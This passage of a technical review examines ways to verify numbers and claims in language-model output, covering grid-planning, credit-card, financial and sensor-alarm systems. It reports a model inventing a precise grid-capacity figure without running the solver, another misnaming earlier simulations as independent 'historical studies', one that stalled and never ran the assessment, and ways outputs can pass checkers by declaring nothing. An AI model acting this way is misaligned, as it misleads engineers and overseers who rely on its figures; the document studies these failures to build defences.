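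GPT-4's biographies with references matched the dataset's sample biographies slightly better than its ordinary ones did. For basketball games, the texts with references were usually a little lower in quality than ordinary output.

SymGen prevents a model from altering values, but not from referring to the wrong ones. The model can insert a player's assists in a sentence about rebounds, and the surrounding words can also be wrong. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting text may be easy to trace but still incorrect.

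They also tested whether seeing the source of each number helps people find mistakes. Sixty participants compared game summaries with the statistics. Each faulty summary had one number taken from the wrong field, which differed from the correct value by at most two. In half of the summaries each participant checked, pointing at a number showed which field it came from. Participants took 20% less time with these summaries but were no better at spotting the errors.

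This is evidence against the idea that readers will catch a wrong record behind a verified badge, because the information that would have exposed the error was available. The participants also felt 5% more confident in their answers without being more accurate. Still, saving a fifth of the checking time is useful, and SymGen removes one kind of error before anyone has to check. When every number in an answer comes directly from a record, there is little reason to have the model generate it.

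### Units, signs, dates and calculated figures

A number can have the right digits but the wrong unit. If growth goes from 5% to 6%, it has risen by 1 percentage point, or by 20%, so "growth rose by 1%" is wrong. Solatorio's formulas assume that software has converted the displayed number into the record's unit, but in the sample prompt "USD" is outside the tag. A check of only the tagged text would pass the same number followed by "pesos".

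Checks can misjudge a number's sign because text often expresses the sign in words. If the record holds −5.7, a direct comparison with the 5.7 in "the economy shrank by 5.7%" rejects a correct sentence, and if the record holds 5.7, it accepts a false one. A check that rounds to whole numbers can also confuse growth of 0.3% with a decline of 0.3%, since both round to zero. A developer can avoid these errors by having code choose between "grew" and "shrank".

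Software has to convert dates to one format before comparing them, because no rule for numbers will match "3 December" with "2026-12-03". A wrong year also turns a correct growth rate into a false claim. The claim record includes the year, so a developer could require a tag for it and compare it separately.

A search for digits misses numbers written as words. "Nearly six percent" is fairly easy to convert, but "doubled" is harder because checking it takes two records and a calculation. The search also mistakenly flags names such as G20.

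Perhaps the most common difficulty is calculated figures, which may not appear in the source. In one *VeriFin* example, the question is what Apple's total operating expenses were in fiscal 2025. The table lists $34,550 million for research and development and $27,601 million for selling and administration, which add up to $62,151 million. The test removes that total from the table but leaves the previous year's, $57,467 million. A validator that searches the table for the answer would reject the correct total and accept the previous year's.

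Hall and colleagues avoid this by working out the answer separately. US companies file their accounts in a format called XBRL, which labels each figure with its concept, period and unit. Their system checks an answer as follows:

1. A language model reads the question and proposes which figures and which formula it requires.
2. Code looks for each figure in the filing and accepts it only if the concept, period and unit fit.
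3. Code accepts the formula only if it comes from the question, from sums declared in the filing, from a list of standard financial measures or from a definition in the filing.
4. A solver calculates the result and compares it with the answer.

If a figure or formula is missing, the system abstains. The choice of formula doesn't depend on the answer being checked. Otherwise, a model that added the wrong items would also supply the calculation that confirms its mistake.

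On 600 questions answered by the model Qwen3-30B, the system accepted 304 correct answers and no wrong ones, while an LLM judge accepted 166 correct and 87 wrong. The comparison favours the system somewhat, because Hall and colleagues built the questions from the same declared sums that the system uses as formulas. The system also accepted no answers known to be wrong on selected questions from two existing benchmarks, which is better evidence. All these tests were offline, and the method depends on data with labels as thorough as XBRL's.

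SymGen uses a lighter method for calculated figures, in which the model writes an expression, such as the sum of two quarters' scores, and code evaluates it. On 200 school mathematics problems with one number made very large, GPT-4 got 64% right when it did the arithmetic in its text and 75% when it wrote expressions. Most of the remaining errors presumably came from wrong expressions, which the code evaluates without checking whether they fit the problem.

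For longer reports, *VeriGraph* (2026) links each group of claims to the calculation behind it. In a report on payments, it links the statement that there were 138,236 transactions across 5 merchants to the code that counted them. Proof-Carrying Numbers doesn't yet cover calculated figures, though Solatorio proposes extending it to formulas over several records. Until then, the 0.5 in "grew 0.5 points faster than its neighbour" will at best be a bare number, even if both growth rates are in the claim set.

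### Answers that bypass the solver

The system can compare a number with the source only if it has consulted the source. The assistant in Data360 Chat decides whether to look anything up. According to the World Bank's *FAQ*, it may treat a question as general knowledge and answer without the data tool, which leaves no records to check the answer's numbers against.

Shamseldein (2026) describes *Grid-Mind*, an assistant for studying whether a power grid can take a new generator or a large consumer such as a data centre. A language model interprets the request and calls simulation tools. In one trial on a standard test network with 118 connection points, called buses, a user asked for the maximum load at bus 14. The model, DeepSeek-R1, answered about 127 megawatts without running any simulation. The solver calculated a limit of 3.9 megawatts, about 33 times lower.

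The solver finds the limit by repeated halving. It tests whether the grid can take a load at the midpoint of a range, keeps the half that contains the limit, and stops when the range is narrower than 1 megawatt. From a range of 0 to 500 megawatts, that takes about nine rounds, each with a full assessment of the grid. The model produced its number without running any of these assessments, but the number looks as precise as a simulated one.

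Shamseldein added three defences:

- The prompt forbids specific electrical values unless they come from a simulation in the current conversation or from a published standard.
- Before the model sees a question, code checks whether it asks about capacity at a particular bus or about the best bus for capacity. If so, code runs the solver directly, or first asks for missing details such as the type of connection.
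- After the model answers, a scanner searches for patterns such as a number followed by "MW". If it finds one and no suitable simulation tool ran during that turn, it adds a warning and suggests a simulation.

The second defence is the strongest because the model cannot skip the solver. Shamseldein describes it as impossible to bypass for capacity questions, but this holds only for questions the code recognizes. A user who asks whether "a big data centre near bus 14 would be a problem" may still get an answer the model generated without the solver.

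An *ablation*, a test that removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, compared Grid-Mind with and without the second and third defences. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 each received eight capacity questions, and DeepSeek-V3 also received two others. The scanner found no invented numbers in any condition, because both models called the solver every time, even without those defences.

The test therefore doesn't show that the defences prevent invented answers. The prompt's prohibition was in force throughout and may have been enough, or the original failure may be rare. Eight questions are too few to tell, since a model that invents an answer 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of inventing none in eight questions. The measured benefit was speed, as the average response time with the two defences fell from 94 to 28 seconds for DeepSeek-R1 and from 36 to 25 seconds for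 DeepSeek-V3.

Forcing the solver to run is still a sensible precaution, given how wrong the answer was and how little the routing code costs. The scanner is a weaker safeguard, for several reasons:

- It recognizes fixed patterns, so it may miss "a bit over a hundred megawatts".
- It looks for harmless phrases, such as references to grid standards, within a window of 150 characters. An invented number close to such a phrase may escape.
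- It checks whether a suitable tool ran during the turn, not whether the number came from that tool. If the model runs a voltage calculation and then invents a capacity, the scanner adds no warning.
- It leaves the invented number in the answer, so an engineer would still see 127 megawatts, followed by advice to run a simulation.

Tagging each number, as in Proof-Carrying Numbers, would fix the third weakness by tying the capacity to the solver's result. Because someone may base a grid connection on this figure, the system should also withhold any untagged value instead of adding a warning. SymGen's method would suit the final answer, since the solver returns a single limit that code can insert.

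Even then, the sentence around the number would need checking. Grid-Mind stores earlier results to answer follow-up questions, and the model sometimes presented a simulation from the same conversation as "historical studies". The figure was genuine, but the user would have thought independent evidence supported it. Shamseldein now labels stored results as earlier simulations from the current session and tells the model not to call them anything else.

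A model can also avoid inventing numbers by never answering. In a small trial with eight complete requests, GPT-4o kept asking for confirmation and never ran the grid assessment. The scanner would have given no warnings, even though the user would have had no study.

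## Four rules for every claim in credit card recommendations

VERITYGATE is Gupta's checker for credit card recommendations. Before the model's explanation of the optimiser's choice reaches the user, VERITYGATE checks its numbers, its names and the kind of evidence behind each statement.

### The evidence graph and the declared fields

Code first turns the optimiser's output into an *evidence graph*, a set of records with links between related ones. Each record has a type. For example, a "winner by category" record holds the best card for dining and the runner-up, and a "fee break-even" record holds a card's fee and the amount at which the card pays for itself. A typical graph has 14 to 22 records. From these, code compiles a list of allowed names (cards, spending categories and currencies) and a list of allowed numbers, usually 80 to 110.

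The model receives the graph and both lists. Instead of free prose, it returns a list of claims, each with six fields:

- an identifier
- a claim type, such as "comparison" or "fee justification"
- the text for the user
- the evidence records that the claim cites
- the names it uses
- the numbers it uses

The checker inspects the claim type and the last three fields, which the model fills in itself. Because it never reads the text, it is very fast (about 9 microseconds for an explanation with 14 claims), but it depends on the model declaring everything it writes.

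### The four rules

A claim has to pass all four rules, which Gupta calls gates:

1. *Evidence:* every cited record exists in the graph.
2. *Names:* every declared name is on the allowed list.
3. *Numbers:* every declared number is on the allowed list, in exactly the same format.
4. *Type:* the claim cites the kind of record that its type requires.

The type rule is specific to credit cards:

| Claim type | Evidence it must cite |
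|---|---|
| Comparison | Winner by category |
| Fee justification | Fee break-even |
| Cap switch (moving spending to another card at a limit) | Cap hit and, if the graph has one, allocation segment |
| Assumption | Assumption |
| Allocation or threshold | None |

The system drops every claim that fails and joins the text of the others into the explanation. Here are an accepted and a rejected claim, which Gupta simplified from real output:

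| | Fee justification | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Text | "us-bank-altitude-go earns $1031.00, credits $0.00, fee $0.00" | "citi-strata-elite wins DINING (delta $691.60 over amex-gold)" |
| Evidence | Record 5 exists | Record 7 exists |
| Names | The card is allowed | amex-gold is not allowed |
| Numbers | 1031.00 is allowed | 691.60 is allowed |
| Type | Record 5 is a fee break-even record | Record 7 is a winner-by-category record |
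| Result | Accepted | Rejected |

The rules check each field separately, and none checks that a number belongs to the card named in the claim. Suppose the model had written that chase-freedom-flex earns $1031.00 and cited the same record. If that card were anywhere in the graph, the claim would pass, even though the $1031.00 belongs to the other card.

This is a realistic mistake. *When Self-Verification Hurts* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a financial answer that put two correct values from a company filing in each other's columns. A general check confirmed that both numbers were in the filing but did not correct the swap. VERITYGATE could catch such errors by requiring the name and the number to come from the cited record. The records already contain the necessary fields, so this would probably be a small change.

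A claim can also have the right names and numbers but get the relation between them backwards. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) gave a language model, Phi-2, the four main factors behind a loan applicant's risk score, including whether each one raised or lowered the risk. In a case they checked by hand, the model described three factors as raising the risk when they had lowered it. All the names were correct, so a list of allowed names would not have caught the error. Phi-2 is small and old, and a current model would presumably make this mistake less often. But giving an applicant the wrong reason for a refusal is a serious problem for a lender even if it happens rarely. Code could check each factor's direction if the model had to output it explicitly.

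### The experiment

Gupta generated 50 household spending profiles and paired every profile with each of three goals: cashback, flexible points and points in a particular programme. For each of these 150 cases, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each wrote two explanations, one from a prompt with the full evidence and one from a prompt with only a summary of the chosen cards and the overall totals. The test ran once without repair and once with a repair pass, and each run produced 900 explanations.

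No cardholder read the explanations, and Gupta has not tried the checker in another domain, though the paper suggests medicine and loans.

The *survival rate* is the share of claims that pass all four rules:

| Model and prompt | Survival, no repair | Survival, one repair | Verified claims per explanation, no repair | Verified claims per explanation, one repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, full evidence | 19.7% | 28.0% | 1.60 | 1.74 |
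| GPT-4o-mini, summary | 26.1% | 25.6% | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full evidence | 40.1% | 41.3% | 4.29 | 3.58 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, summary | 21.6% | 22.0% | 0.99 | 1.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, full evidence | 52.1% | 54.3% | 7.15 | 6.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, summary | 43.2% | 41.6% | 2.36 | 2.21 |

### Why most rejected claims are not hallucinations

With full evidence and no repair, the checker rejected 80.3% of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9% of Sonnet's. These are rejection rates, not hallucination rates, and Sonnet's has almost nothing to do with invented facts. Across 150 explanations, Sonnet declared no forbidden names or numbers and cited one record that did not exist. Nearly all its rejected claims, 985 of them, broke only the type rule.

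The first prompt showed the models the type of every record but did not tell them which type each kind of claim must cite. In a small rerun, Gupta checked the citations in 139 violations of the type rule. All but one of these claims cited evidence, but of the wrong type. For example, 25 of the 40 rejected fee justifications cited a winner-by-category record. A claim that cites the wrong type of record may well still be true.

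GPT-4o-mini made more substantive errors, including 388 number errors before repair. But some of these are only differences in format, so the 80.3% is not its hallucination rate either.

Poor citations can make a model look much less accurate in other settings too. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to answer questions about medical guidelines and support each claim with a verbatim quote. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotes for 98.0% of its claims, but an LLM judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1%. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the share rose to 85.1%. The source therefore fully supported most of the claims, but the model had quoted too little of it.

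Sonnet's true hallucination rate is probably far below 47.9%, but the experiment cannot determine it. The checker misses some false claims, such as a number attached to the wrong card. The software also skipped claims it could not parse, and Gupta did not save the original lists, so nobody can tell how many claims the rates leave out.

The models still broke the type rule most often after repair, even though the error messages had told them exactly which evidence was missing. The rule was broken in 97.0% of the rejected claims from GPT-4o-mini, 98.7% from Llama and 100% from Sonnet, though some of these claims also broke another rule. Adding the rules to the first prompt would be an obvious improvement, but it might not be enough, since Sonnet often broke them even after a reminder. Gupta suggests restricting the output format during generation.

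It may be simpler to have code choose the records and the model write one claim about each. The claim type and the citation would then be correct from the start, and the model would only have to phrase the claim, as in the sleep pipeline.

### A better rate with less to read

GPT-4o-mini's survival rate before repair was higher with the summary (26.1%) than with the full evidence (19.7%), but the explanations written from the summary contained fewer verified claims (1.29 against 1.60). Someone who looked only at the survival rate would miss this difference and might conclude that the full evidence did harm.

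Dividing the verified claims by the survival rate shows that the model made about 8.1 claims per explanation with the full evidence and about 4.9 with the summary. The claims made from the summary also contained fewer names and numbers that could fail the check. The reader got less information, even though a larger share of the claims passed. Gupta committed before the main runs to reporting both measures, which is good practice for any system that filters claims.

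Verification also means less in the summary version. That prompt contained no evidence identifiers, so a claim could pass only if the model guessed an identifier correctly or chose a claim type that needs no evidence. A verified claim may therefore be an allocation claim that cited nothing.

Strict filtering can have a much larger effect. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) scored each claim by its similarity to the retrieved passages and removed claims below a threshold. They tested GPT-6 Luna on 60 questions from Natural Questions, a standard benchmark. Without the filter, 65.3% of its answers were fully supported. With the strictest filter, only 17.2% of the questions still got an answer with any content, and 89.1% of those answers were fully supported.

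Rehman and Yeh's overall measure counts an empty answer as fully supported because it contains no unsupported claims. The strictest filter scores about 98% on this measure, although it leaves more than four in five questions unanswered. Rehman and Yeh therefore report the share of non-empty answers separately.

VERITYGATE produced empty explanations too. With full evidence and one repair pass, no claim survived in 24.7% of GPT-4o-mini's explanations and 1.3% of Sonnet's. The survival rate does not show this because it pools the claims from all explanations. An output that the software could not parse adds no claims, so it does not affect the rate.

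Gupta suggests requiring a minimum number of claims, falling back to a template or using a stronger model. A template is probably the best option for this product, because the accepted claim about us-bank-altitude-go is already a row of figures in a fixed order, which code could write directly from the optimiser's output. Gupta never tested a template, so there is no evidence that the models explain the choice of card any better than one would.

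### What repair gained and cost

In the repair pass, the model receives the original prompt again with up to ten error messages, such as "citedEntity not allowed: amex-gold". It then writes a complete new list of claims, and the system keeps whichever list has fewer rejected ones. These are the changes with full evidence, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Survival rate, percentage points | Verified claims per explanation |
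|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +8.3 (4.3 to 12.5) | +0.14 (−0.17 to 0.47) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.2 (−1.3 to 3.6) | −0.71 (−1.05 to −0.37) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.2 (0.4 to 4.1) | −0.47 (−0.86 to −0.08) |

The repair pass helped GPT-4o-mini most. Its number errors fell from 388 to 97, although the increase in verified claims is too small to distinguish from chance.

Sonnet's survival rate rose after repair, but the figures imply that its 150 explanations had about 70 fewer verified claims as well as about 145 fewer rejected ones. The filter removes rejected claims anyway, so the user only sees the loss of verified ones. On these measures, an extra model call made the explanations from Sonnet and Llama slightly worse. A second repair pass with Sonnet showed no clear benefit, changing the survival rate by 0.8 points (interval −1.2 to 2.8).

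Gupta attributes the lost claims to the models becoming more conservative and dropping claims they could not support. The selection rule may also be responsible. If the first list has twelve verified claims and two rejected ones, and the second has three verified and one rejected, the system keeps the second. It would be better to keep every verified claim and ask the model to replace only the rejected ones. Gupta also proposes choosing the better of the original and repaired explanations in each case, but the results above do not use this policy.

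Damage to correct content is a general problem with repair, and Guo and colleagues give a simple rule for when repair is worthwhile. Let *m* be the share of required facts that a draft misses or gets wrong, *f* the share of these that repair recovers, and *d* the share of correct facts that it damages. The expected gain is

G = m·f − (1 − m)·d

so repair breaks even when m = d / (f + d).

In tests on questions about company finances, three open models simply checked and revised their own drafts. On average, they recovered 8.1% of the facts they had missed and damaged 6.7% of those they had right. At these rates, revision helps only when a draft gets more than about 45% of the required facts wrong. A draft that gets 20% wrong becomes worse by 3.7 percentage points on average. This kind of repair may therefore help a weak model, but it usually won't help a good one.

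Guo and colleagues got better results by first estimating whether a draft needed repair, then pointing the model to the relevant passage and limiting what it could change. Their method recovered 14.6% of the missed facts and damaged 2.1% of the correct ones. These averages include drafts the method left alone, so the damage was lower partly because it intervened less often.

More specific error messages may also help. Hall and colleagues tested this on their own benchmark, using answers that their financial checker had rejected. A general request to revise the calculation recovered 23.1% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers. A message that identified the conflicting figures recovered 40.5% at the first attempt and 55.6% within three. The rates come from different subsets of questions, so easier cases may explain part of the difference. Still, they suggest that further attempts can be worthwhile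 when the remaining errors are wrong calculations, unlike Sonnet's, which were nearly all wrong citations.

### Where people disagreed with the checker

Gupta asked three people with computer science backgrounds whether each of 25 claims used only names and numbers from the evidence shown to them. The checker had accepted 10 of the claims and rejected 15 under the evidence, name or number rules. Pairs of raters agreed 74% of the time on average, but the majority verdict of all three matched the checker on only 12 of 24 claims, about what chance would produce.

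The checker rejected four claims that all three raters accepted, mainly because of number formats. One of these claims assigned $2400.00 of online spending to one card and $6000.00 to another. Both amounts were right and had the required format in the text, but the model had entered the second as 6000.0 in the declared field, so the checker rejected the claim. Comparing the numbers by value would solve this.

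The raters also unanimously rejected a claim that the checker had accepted. Its text mentioned "general purchases", a phrase not on the list of allowed names. The model had left the declared fields empty, so the checker had nothing to compare.

The second mismatch is more worrying because it lets unsupported text through. A claim that declares nothing automatically passes the evidence, name and number rules, and if its type is "allocation" or "threshold", it passes all four. Repair could encourage this. If the model gets an error message that the number 4 is not allowed, it can remove the number from the text or only from the declared field, and the checker accepts either change. Gupta did not measure how often this happens.

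A developer could partly close the gap by having code extract every number and card name from the text and reject the claim if any of them is undeclared. This would catch a hidden "4%", but probably not "general purchases", which looks like ordinary wording. Gupta recommends adding a check of the prose but did not run any of the established faithfulness scorers on these explanations, so it is unknown how many errors they would find.

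The disagreement among the raters is weak support for mechanical checking. Gupta cites it because the checker always returns the same verdict, but a checker can make the same mistake every time. The raters were unanimous in only five of the 12 cases in which the majority disagreed with the checker. The study is small, but it gives little reason to trust the name and number rules in their current form.

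The type rule did better in a separate study of 25 claims it had rejected. For 22 of them, a majority of the raters agreed that the cited evidence was unsuitable. One rater agreed less often because they accepted a record of the final totals as evidence for a comparison, which seems reasonable. The sample contained no accepted claims, so the study did not measure how often the rule accepts an unsuitable citation. The raters judged only the citations, and a claim with an unsuitable citation can still be true.

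### A judge that chose the first explanation

Gupta also used GPT-4o to judge which explanations were more useful, the filtered ones or the unfiltered ones that the models had written from the summary. GPT-4o was given the user's goal and the chosen cards, but not the evidence or which text had passed the checker. It judged 150 pairs twice, with the order of the two texts reversed the second time.

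The judge chose the first explanation in 83% of the 300 calls, and reversing the order changed the winner in 66% of the pairs. Since the judge never declared a tie, these figures show that in nearly all the pairs where the winner changed, the judge chose whichever explanation came first. In the other 34% of pairs, the same explanation won from both positions, so votes for the first position in these pairs make up 17% of all calls. The remaining votes for the first position, 66% of all calls, must come from pairs in which the judge chose the first explanation both times.

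The average scores imply that the judge preferred the unfiltered text in roughly six out of seven of the pairs it judged consistently. This is not surprising, because the unfiltered text is a complete explanation, while the filtered text is just the surviving claims joined together. The preference is not evidence about faithfulness, because the judge could not check either text against the optimiser's output.

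The position effect in Gupta's test is unusually large. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured how far 21 judges departed from choosing each position half the time. On a common benchmark of general questions, GPT-4o was off by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 33 in Gupta's test. The largest departure was 19.2 points, for the small model Qwen 3 8B. A developer therefore cannot rely on a published figure for a judge and has to measure the effect on the product's own texts.

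Swapping the order of the options can reveal a judge model's position bias, but repeating the same question does not. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs, even though both had a strong position bias. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, the judges kept their verdict after a swap in only 64.8% of comparisons on average.

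A fixed correction in favour of the second position would not work for every judge either. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. The model chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in one.

The layout of the prompt may explain part of the difference. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) had four judges compare summaries of about equal length. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed 24% to 53% of the verdicts. The judges usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the beginning of the prompt to the end often changed which position they favoured. In Gupta's prompt, the description of the cards came immediately before the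 first explanation, which fits this pattern, though Gupta did not test other layouts.

Zarei and colleagues reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44% to 65% by letting the judges call a pair equal and making them assess each criterion before deciding. Allowing ties may not be enough on its own, since Gupta's judge had that option and never used it. The safest procedure is to run every comparison in both orders and count a preference only when the two verdicts agree. In Gupta's test, this would have left about 51 of the 150 pairs.

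## Sensor alarm explanations with a template as the fallback

When no claim passes VERITYGATE's rules, the user gets an empty explanation. Klymenko's system for explaining sensor alarms shows a template instead. It also shows the template when the model's server is down, so the operator always gets some explanation.

The system monitors readings such as the level of a tank. An unexpected reading can mean that the process has changed, which the plant's operators handle; that the instrument is failing, which needs a technician; or that the value was corrupted between the instrument and the screen, which requires repairing the software or network that carried it. Mistaking one cause for another can send a technician to a working sensor.

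Ordinary statistical code makes this decision. The detectors come from *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* (Klymenko, 2026) and look for patterns such as a value that repeats exactly or noise that grows. A fixed table of rules maps these patterns to one of the three causes or to "undetermined". A local language model then explains the decision in two or three sentences.

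### The six rules and the template

The model receives the decision, the evidence behind it and a list of eight follow-up checks, two for each possible decision. It returns a cause, an explanation and one of the checks. The operator sees this reply only if it passes six rules:

1. *Format:* the reply is a single JSON object with the three required fields.
2. *Cause:* the stated cause is the one the detectors chose.
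3. *Numbers:* every number in the explanation appears in the facts, allowing for rounding.
4. *Next check:* the recommended check is on the list for that cause.
5. *No contradiction:* no sentence asserts a different cause. Code looks for this with a list of phrases.
6. *Length:* the explanation has at most 80 words.

Let F be the facts of an incident and r the model's reply. Each rule Rᵢ gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, and the gate multiplies the results:

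G(F, r) = R₁(F, r) · R₂(F, r) · … · R₆(F, r)

A single failure makes G zero, and a failed call to the model counts as zero too. The operator then sees

E(F, r) = r if G(F, r) = 1, and T(F) otherwise.

Code fills the template, T(F), with the decided cause, what that cause means, the first two lines of evidence, the times and the first permitted check.

The template passes all six rules, so the displayed text passes them whatever the model writes. This is a guarantee *by construction*, meaning it follows from how the code works and does not depend on the model following instructions. It still holds if a developer switches to a worse model or a careless prompt. It requires a correct template, and an automatic test checks the template against the rules for every cause.

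The guarantee covers only what the rules can detect. If an explanation asserts another cause in words that are not on the phrase list, it passes rule 5 and the operator sees it. This is still better than relying on the prompt. For credit decisions, Pratama and Tseng recommend the same combination of automatic checks and a template.

### Almost every explanation passed

Klymenko tested the system offline on 260 simulated incidents from a tank and a heated vessel, 20 for each of 13 kinds of fault. Four open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters explained every incident. One of the four, Qwen2.5 7B, explained them all twice, once in each of two software frameworks, for a total of 1,300 explanations.

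The gate accepted 1,296 of the 1,300 replies. The four rejected replies all came from Mistral 7B, which had left out the closing brace of the JSON object. No reply named a cause other than the decided one, used a number that was not in the facts, or recommended a check for another cause.

Gupta's checker rejected far more than Klymenko's, probably in part because only Klymenko's prompt stated the rules from the start. The sensor task is also easier, since the model only has to copy one cause and choose between two suitable checks.

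The experiment shows that these models can follow the rules, but it barely tests how well the rules catch violations, because no reply broke any rule except the one on format. To measure the catch rate, someone would have to plant wrong causes and invented numbers in the replies and count how many the gate stops.

### What one rater found in the accepted explanations

Klymenko also read a random sample of 50 accepted explanations, ten from each combination of model and framework, and rated 46 as faithful to the decision and the evidence behind it. Qwen2.5 7B wrote the four unfaithful ones, two with each framework, and each contained a claim that the evidence did not support. One explanation from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 also contained an unsupported claim, but Klymenko still rated it as faithful.

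Klymenko built the system and was the only rater. The rating is good evidence that certain errors get past the rules, because the explanations and notes are public and anyone can compare them with the evidence. It is weaker evidence that the other 46 explanations are sound. Someone who knows what the detectors' output meant may read a vague sentence generously, and without a second rater we can't tell how often this happened. The samples are also small. If one in ten of a model's explanations were wrong, a sample of ten would still contain no errors about 35% of the time.

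Klymenko's notes also describe ten explanations with milder faults that did not count as unfaithful. Seven named one specific kind of data corruption when the evidence listed three alternatives, two misused a number, and one called an undetermined decision a sensor issue. A stricter rater who counted these ten and all five unsupported claims would find 35 sound explanations out of 50 instead of 46.

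The seven explanations named one kind of corruption partly because the evidence given to the model described the values only as "outside the declared range, missing, or at a boundary value". The code that checks incoming values could remove this ambiguity by reporting which of these had happened.

### A real number in the wrong role

The two explanations that misused a number stated that a sensor's value had been stuck for 40 seconds. The number 40 was in the facts, so it passed rule 3, but it was the time between the first alarm and the detectors' decision. The detectors normally wait 40 readings before they decide, and the simulation counts one reading as one second. The figure therefore reflects the detectors' settings, not how long the fault lasted. In the simulation, stuck values last from 30 to 200 seconds.

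An operator could reasonably conclude from such an explanation that the sensor had recovered after 40 seconds. Tagging the number with its record, as in Proof-Carrying Numbers, would not prevent this. The simplest fix is probably to withhold numbers the model doesn't need. The screen can show the alarm and decision times separately, with labels written by code.

The four unfaithful explanations correctly gave an instrument fault as the cause but described the wrong kind. In three, the evidence showed that the sensor's noise had grown, but the model described a bias, a constant error in one direction. The fourth described a sudden jump as "bias or drift", although a drift is gradual. For the same jump, the 32-billion-parameter model listed every kind of instrument fault it had been given, including the right one and several that the evidence did not support.

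Rules 2 and 5 miss these errors because they compare only the broad cause. Klymenko suggests adding a rule for the kind of fault when the evidence identifies one. It often does, because the detectors' table has separate rows for saturation, stuck values, growing noise and jumps faster than the process could move. Code could pass the kind of fault to the model as a separate field and require the model to return the same value, as it does for the cause.

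### Explaining a decision that is wrong

In 26 of the 260 incidents, the detectors identified the wrong cause. Every accepted explanation for these incidents repeated that cause, as rule 2 requires, so it matched the detectors' output but was wrong about the cause.

The wrong decisions involved 20 instrument faults and six process changes. The 20 faults were probably all sensors that had slowly drifted from the true value. The test contained exactly 20 drifting sensors, and in the full benchmark, detectors that relied on a single sensor attributed only 2 of 207 detected drifts to the instrument and 176 to process changes.

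No algorithm that uses only the level sensor's readings can tell sensor drift from a real change in level, unless the change is faster than the tank could fill. Klymenko writes a reading as y = x + b + n, where x is the true level, b is the sensor's error and n is random noise. If the tank fills by 1 cm a minute, x grows. If the level stays constant and the sensor drifts by 1 cm a minute, b grows by the same amount, and the readings y are statistically identical. Adding a second sensor that measures how fast the level is changing removes most of the problem. With it, the detectors attributed 198 of 213 detected drifts correctly.

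The explanations don't convey this uncertainty. In one of them, the largest model described a temperature rise as "a genuine process change" because its rate was plausible. A drifting thermometer could produce the same evidence and presumably the same sentence. In the benchmark, a verdict of "process change" from a single sensor was right only about 75% of the time. Code could add a fixed sentence to these explanations, warning that a slowly drifting sensor would look the same. This would be easy and would probably help the operator more than better prose.

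Quoting evidence may even make a wrong decision more convincing. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors answered questions alone and then with a model's advice. When they judged that a cited source supported the advice, they adopted correct advice more often (77%, against 34% without such support) but resisted wrong advice less often (35%, against 92%). The comparison was not randomised, and wrong advice with a good citation may simply have been harder to spot. Plant operators may also behave differently from doctors.

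The test also did not cover false alarms, because Klymenko drew all 260 incidents from faults and changes that the simulation had introduced. On recordings from a real water-circulation rig, the detectors raised 46 false alarms an hour and labelled 80 of the 92 as process changes. Many of these alarms reflected real movements that the dataset does not count as anomalies, but an operator would still find them a nuisance. Each one could receive a fluent explanation that passes all six rules.

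### Passing the rules by saying little

The six rules don't require an explanation to include anything about the incident beyond its cause. Klymenko therefore measured specificity as the share of accepted explanations that include at least one number from the lines of evidence. Alarm times and the sensor's permitted range do not count.

| Model | Accepted | Quotes a measurement | Median length | Median response time |
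|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 260 of 260 | 13.8% | 11 words | 0.23 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, first framework | 260 of 260 | 15.0% | 14 words | 0.47 s |
| Qwen2.5 7B, second framework | 260 of 260 | 15.4% | 14 words | 0.46 s |
| Mistral 7B | 256 of 260 | 44.9% | 27 words | 0.61 s |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 260 of 260 | 64.6% | 30 words | 14.7 s |

One of Llama's explanations was "The measured quantity itself changed, indicating a problem with the process". This only defines a process change, so it would fit any other one equally well. Eight of the ten Llama explanations in the rated sample restated a definition in this way. Llama also had a perfect acceptance rate and no unsupported claims in that sample, so ranking the models by either measure would put the least informative one at the top.

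A model can be more specific without making more errors. The ten rated explanations from Mistral 7B contained no unsupported claims either, and Mistral quoted measurements about three times as often as Llama or Qwen2.5 7B. Qwen is about the same size as Mistral, so size does not fully explain the difference. Mistral may be the best compromise of the four, since it answers in well under a second and its missing braces are easy to repair.

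The template is more specific than most of the small models' explanations because it always includes two lines of evidence. When the gate accepts one of Llama's definitions, the operator loses information that the template would have shown. A seventh rule could replace every explanation that lacks a measurement with the template. Llama's text would then appear in only about 14% of incidents, so the product might not need the model. Klymenko did not test such a rule or ask operators whether they preferred the models' explanations to the template.

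Counting quoted measurements is an easy way to notice generic text, but the count would be a poor target to optimise. An explanation can be specific without a number, as in "The reading has frozen at its last value". A number may also mean little to the reader. The largest model reported one temperature change as "4.23σ", or 4.23 times the sensor's normal noise, but an operator would rather know that the temperature had changed by about 0.4 °C.

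A template is specific only if code has facts to put in it. *Less Is More* (2026) describes a mobile word game in which a small model on the phone writes the hints. If the model fails, the game shows generic hints from a template. The model supplies the content of the hints as well as the wording, so the fallback keeps the game playable but loses the specifics that made them useful.

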